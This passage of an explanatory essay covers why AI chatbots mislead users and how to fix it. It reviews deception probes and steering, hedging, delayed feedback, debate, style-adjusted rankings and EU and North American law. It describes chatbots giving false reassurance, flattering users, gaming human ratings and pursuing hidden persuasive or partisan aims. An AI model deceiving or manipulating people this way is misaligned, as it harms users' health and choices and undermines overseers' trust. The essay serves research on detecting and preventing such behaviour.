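A probe, such as those Wen and colleagues trained, is a small classifier that learns to tell honest outputs from deceptive ones using the model's internal activity. It can do this without detecting an intent to deceive. If every deceptive example in its training data is also false, or comes from a character in a story, the probe can score well by picking up falsehood or role-play instead.

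Gupta and colleagues tested two existing deception probes on outputs that were false but fooled nobody. The model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", or reciting an actor's line, such as a student's invented excuse about a grandmother's surgery. The probes flagged 87 to 100 per cent of these outputs as deceptive. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs, one probe flagged 96 per cent of the answers and the other flagged 4 per cent.

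False content alone cannot explain the probes' scores. When the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's deceptive statement, the probes flagged fewer than 36 per cent of its outputs, although the false content was still there. The model often added remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version", which may have lowered the score because the researchers averaged it over the whole response. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes respond to some mixture of false information, role-play and talk about deception. They tested only two probes on one model, and better training examples might produce better probes.

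Researchers usually get examples of deception by telling models to lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared these with cases where Llama 3.1 70B had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. Probes trained on uninstructed deception were 98 per cent accurate on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception were at best 89 per cent accurate on uninstructed deception. Probes that also had to distinguish inventions from omissions did far worse. After training on instructed examples, they correctly identified only 16 per cent of uninstructed inventions and 39 per cent of uninstructed omissions.

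These results are more encouraging than the failed probe in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but they concern a different problem. Luikham's prompts stated the truth and gave the model a reason to hide it, whereas a chatbot that learned from its raters to answer with a plain yes may not be hiding anything.

A probe can also find a pattern that accompanies deception without causing it. Luikham tried to reduce deception by steering the model. The most effective patterns came from the last word fragment of the prompt, before the model began its answer. But probes for uninstructed deception were barely better than chance at that point. Detecting deception and controlling it seem to require different information, at least in this model.

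For this reason, Gupta and colleagues want researchers to intervene on a pattern before they call it a cause. One study they cite found a single pattern behind models' refusals of harmful requests. Removing it stopped the refusals and left the models' general abilities almost unchanged. Researchers could run a similar test on the pharmacy's chatbot by finding a pattern that represents a likely sale, removing it, and checking whether false assurances become rarer while the rest of its advice stays the same. If the chatbot's plain yes came from raters who disliked hesitation, removing that pattern should make little difference.

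## Which remedies fit which cause?

Once an evaluator knows whether a chatbot's false assurance about ibuprofen came from the chatbot's design, its raters or a pharmacy chain's instructions, the people responsible can choose a remedy that fits. Researchers have tested some remedies for each cause, but they have seldom tested the same remedy on more than one cause.

### Redesigning what people see

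Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging a model's accuracy when its wording matched its confidence. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

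Hedges are useful only if they appear mostly on wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges 25, including 15 of the wrong ones. A reader who checks only the hedged answers catches three-quarters of the errors with a quarter of the work. If the chatbot hedged all 100, the reader would have to check everything or learn to ignore the hedges. Hedging also does little about errors the chatbot makes confidently. A clinic's chatbot that learned from outdated leaflets may be confident that ibuprofen is safe. Wording that accurately expressed that confidence would still mislead the patient, so the clinic would have to give the chatbot better leaflets.

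Designers can also remove humanlike cues, such as a name, a face or a chatty manner. There is little evidence that this protects people. A neutral style made no significant difference in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and Kim's results suggest that a humanlike "I'm not sure" is one of the more useful things a chatbot can write. Users may also miss the warmth. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Many users complained that the new model felt cold, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

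Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. An AI system suggested replacements and was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or press a button to see the suggestion. These hurdles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that chose between designs by user ratings would probably drop the hurdles.

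Robots can show their limits through movement. In *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), Minae Kwon, Sandy Huang and Anca Dragan programmed a robot to act out, as far as its body allowed, its attempt at a task it could not complete. People who watched these motions better understood what the robot was trying to do and why it couldn't, and were more willing to work with it in future. This would probably not be enough in an emergency, because half the volunteers in the evacuation experiment had watched the robot get lost and still followed it through the smoke.

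Training a model on human approval can undo several of these remedies. Reward models tend to score hedged answers below confident ones, so if a developer teaches a model to hedge honestly and then trains it on ordinary ratings, the later training may well remove the hedges.

### Changing what earns approval

One partial remedy corrects the votes after people have cast them. Chatbot Arena ranks models by how often people prefer their answers, and a model can climb the ranking by writing longer answers with more formatting. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang added style to the regression behind the ranking:

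P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ*z*))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, *z* measures the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, *z* is based on the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. The regression can separate γ from the models' strengths because each model writes long answers to some prompts and short ones to others.

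Suppose A beats B in 60 per cent of votes and its answers are always twice as long as B's, so that *z* is 1/3. A 60 per cent win rate corresponds to a total of 0.405 inside the brackets. If γ is 1, length accounts for 0.333 of this, leaving 0.072 for the difference in strength. If their answers were the same length, A would win only about 52 per cent of votes.

"Does Style Matter?", a 2024 analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, used regression to control for length, headings, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most. In the adjusted ranking, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. A longer answer sometimes wins because it is more complete, and the adjustment then takes away credit that the model deserved. It also corrects only for measured features, so a model could still gain votes with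 a confident tone or flattery. Adjusting the ranking doesn't change how models are trained, so a developer who trains on the raw votes will keep rewarding length, but could apply the same adjustment to the reward model.

A different approach is to ask for the rating later. A man who has just read that ibuprofen is safe rates the answer by what he expects to happen, and the answer shaped that expectation. If he rated it after a blood test three months later, a false assurance could no longer raise the rating. Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues developed this idea in *RLHS* (2025). Waiting for real consequences would make training very slow, so they simulated the consequences. A chatbot advised a simulated shopper, who rated it only after finding out what the product was really like. In a study with real people, users of the chatbot trained this way reached their goals more often and were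 more satisfied than users of one trained on immediate ratings.

However, the simulation has to include the harm that the advice would cause. If it runs on a model trained on the same outdated leaflets, the simulated patient will take ibuprofen for months and feel fine, and the false assurance will keep its high rating. Delayed feedback therefore works much better for a model that oversells what it could describe accurately than for a design effect that comes from missing knowledge. Waiting for real outcomes helps only if patients trace the harm back to the chatbot.

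Developers can also help raters check an answer while they are rating it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered questions about a passage they could not read. Two models that could read it argued for opposite answers, using quotations from it as support. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help. They became more accurate when the researchers selected debaters for persuasiveness, which is surprising because persuasion training reduced accuracy in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The difference is probably that a debater has an opponent who can point out a misleading quotation, while an ordinary chatbot does not. Debate also requires a second model and more reading for every rating, and it may not work as well where there is no agreed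 text to quote.

Recommender systems can rank posts by what users say they want to see. Milli and colleagues found that this reduced the anger expressed in hypothetical feeds, but mostly by removing posts from the other political side. None of these remedies would fix the pharmacy chain's chatbot. Delayed feedback about sales, for example, would only provide data on which customers came back to buy more.

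### Restricting the persuader

The obvious remedy for optimised persuasion is to remove the persuasive aim. When Sabour and colleagues studied purchase decisions, people switched to a harmful option about half as often with a neutral chatbot as with one that had a hidden aim, so removing that aim would have prevented about half of the switches. A rule against persuasive aims would not have prevented the other half, whatever caused them.

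Developers can refuse to train models on sales or votes, and they can restrict what business customers put in a chatbot's instructions. The usage rules of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid covert political influence campaigns. A company can enforce such rules only where it can see how people use its model. Anyone can download an open model and give it a persuasive aim, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with Llama for their research.

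A complete ban on persuasion would also remove persuasion that people ask for, such as the coaching in education and weight management that El-Sayed and colleagues cite. They would rather target the methods a system uses, and they suggest, among other things, that developers prompt or train models to recognise manipulative text. But they admit that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about his body.

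Some developers have set thresholds for dangerous persuasive ability. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the abilities for which the company promises extra safeguards. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm at large scale. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, but dropped it in April 2025 and left the problem to its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour.

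A manipulation threshold measures what a model can do for someone who wants to manipulate people. A chatbot that tells patients what they like to hear could stay far below it and still do harm every day. The threshold is a reasonable defence against misuse, but a company whose model stays below it has learned little about unintended gaming.

### A bias that half the users noticed

Warnings may not remedy every cause of misleading answers, even though a person on guard should be harder to mislead whatever the cause. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason for this doubt. In the study, 299 American Democrats and Republicans discussed obscure political topics with GPT-3.5 and then divided a city's spare funds between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal for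 some participants and conservative for others, and a third group talked to a neutral version.

People moved towards the chatbot's side, often against their own party. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. When asked afterwards, 54 per cent of those who had used a biased version said that it was probably or definitely biased. Noticing the bias made no significant difference to how far people moved.

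This doesn't prove that awareness is useless, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice the bias, and those who noticed may have met a more blatant version of it. They also warn that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference. Participants who said they knew more than most people about AI were swayed somewhat less in a few of the comparisons, but that evidence is weak too. Still, the result agrees with the study of the slanted writing assistant, where explicit warnings had no effect. A person who learns that a source is biased still has to work out which claims to discount and by how much, and someone who has never heard of covenant marriage has little basis for doing so. The more pointed warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment did help a little.

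The experiment also suggests a problem for filters, because one that looked for manipulative techniques would probably have let both biased chatbots through. The researchers had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations and found no significant difference between the biased and neutral chatbots. The chatbots differed in framing, with the conservative one writing about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about fairness and the most vulnerable residents.

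Even the neutral version shifted both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support, such as building more multifamily housing. The shift doesn't prove a slant, since plain facts about housing may be persuasive on their own. But a rule against partisan instructions wouldn't prevent it.

### How the EU's AI Act treats intent

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans certain manipulative systems. The original proposal covered only systems intended to distort behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later amendments widened it to cases where the distortion is merely an effect. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

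- Somebody sells, deploys or uses the system.
- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission reads "purposefully" as describing the technique and not anyone's state of mind, although the word seems to imply intent. A system can therefore break the law even if no human wanted it to manipulate. It may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data, a point on which the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues, or because those techniques "gamed" human feedback. This is close to a legal description of approval-driven gaming.

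*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) proposed a test for "purposefully" while the law was still a draft. Under this test, a system aims at an outcome if it had other options, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead there, and gains from it. The test would exclude manipulation by chance. It would also require more of the regulator than the Commission's approach does, because it needs evidence about a model's inner workings or its responses to changed conditions, which a regulator with only a log of answers lacks.

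Companies also have a defence, because the ban doesn't apply if manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts may also fall outside the ban if the provider has told users about this and built in safeguards, and nobody intends or deploys the chatbot for sensitive uses such as health.

The law would treat the three ibuprofen chatbots differently. The pharmacy chain gave its chatbot the aim of selling a drug and used false information to do it. Lasting kidney damage is plausibly significant harm, so the chain would be at serious legal risk. The developer that trained on hasty ratings would have to show what it did to prevent the harm, because not intending to mislead anyone would be no defence. The clinic has the most innocent history, but it deployed its chatbot for medical advice,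 so it could not rely on the exemption for invented facts. To find the clinic's chatbot illegal, a regulator would still have to show that a confident tone copied from leaflets is a deceptive technique.

In one of the guidelines' examples, which resembles these cases, a well-being chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise excessively. The Commission considers the system prohibited, whatever its maker intended, if it was foreseeable that users would follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and the maker took no suitable precautions.

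Intent still affects the size of the fine, because the Act lists whether the breach was intentional or negligent among the factors that determine the amount. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act's harm threshold excludes much of what earlier experiments measured. The effects on each individual must be "material and significant", so a default slant that moves a million people by a fraction of a point would probably be allowed. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, expects the Act to miss slower harms as well. Although it covers harm that builds up over time, a chatbot can worsen someone's depression through months of conversations that each look insignificant. Franklin and colleagues saw a related gap in the draft's focus on behaviour, because a system could change what people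 want now and the harmful behaviour might follow much later. The guidelines count effects on opinions and beliefs, but only as part of a distorted decision.

This reading of the law remains largely untested. The guidelines are non-binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The guidelines call for a narrow interpretation of the bans because the fines are so high. When the Commission's powers over AI companies took effect in August 2026, it listed "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks they cover (McNeil, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). But the first enforcement test concerned lab incidents instead, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*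 (2026).

### Rules for platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act suits unintended gaming better in one respect, because no one has to prove a manipulative technique. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. A company can therefore break the law by failing to assess its risks.

The Commission has applied these duties to TikTok. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that features such as infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode", which TikTok called "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the Commission turned to the recommender itself, objecting that it recommends more of whatever a user has watched, including long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make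 TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). This can be a breach even if nobody at TikTok wanted to make users sad.

According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials described the November finding as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a large platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok's own assessments had identified some of the risks, but investigators concluded that the company had not analysed them properly or introduced adequate safeguards. The finding isn't final, and TikTok can contest it. If it stands, the fine could reach 6 per cent of annual worldwide revenue.

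Chatbots are starting to come under the same duties. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services by classifying it as a search engine, which gave OpenAI four months to comply. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) lists effects on users' mental well-being and on elections among the risks OpenAI must assess. A slant too weak to harm any single user could matter here, because the duty concerns the service's effect on society. The stricter duties apply only to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they would not cover the clinic or the pharmacy chain.

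### Deception and companion chatbots in North America

American consumer law doesn't require intent for deception either. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it matters to their choices. The agency can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the injury. To obtain civil penalties for a breach of one of its rules, however, the agency must show that the company knew, or should have known, that it was acting unlawfully.

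A small Canadian case shows how ordinary negligence law can cover an effect of a system's design. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had flown. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and he did not have to show that the airline wanted to mislead him.

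Rules for companion chatbots rely heavily on disclosure. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires operators to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York requires similar reminders for all users of AI companions.

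These reminders tell users that they are talking to an AI, which many of them already know. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that she was typing to a program, and Krook cites evidence that labelling a system as AI can deepen people's trust in it. A reminder also doesn't change the training signal, so a companion that learned to flatter from its users' approval will keep flattering them after the notice. An earlier draft of the California law would also have stopped operators from using unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision before passing the law.
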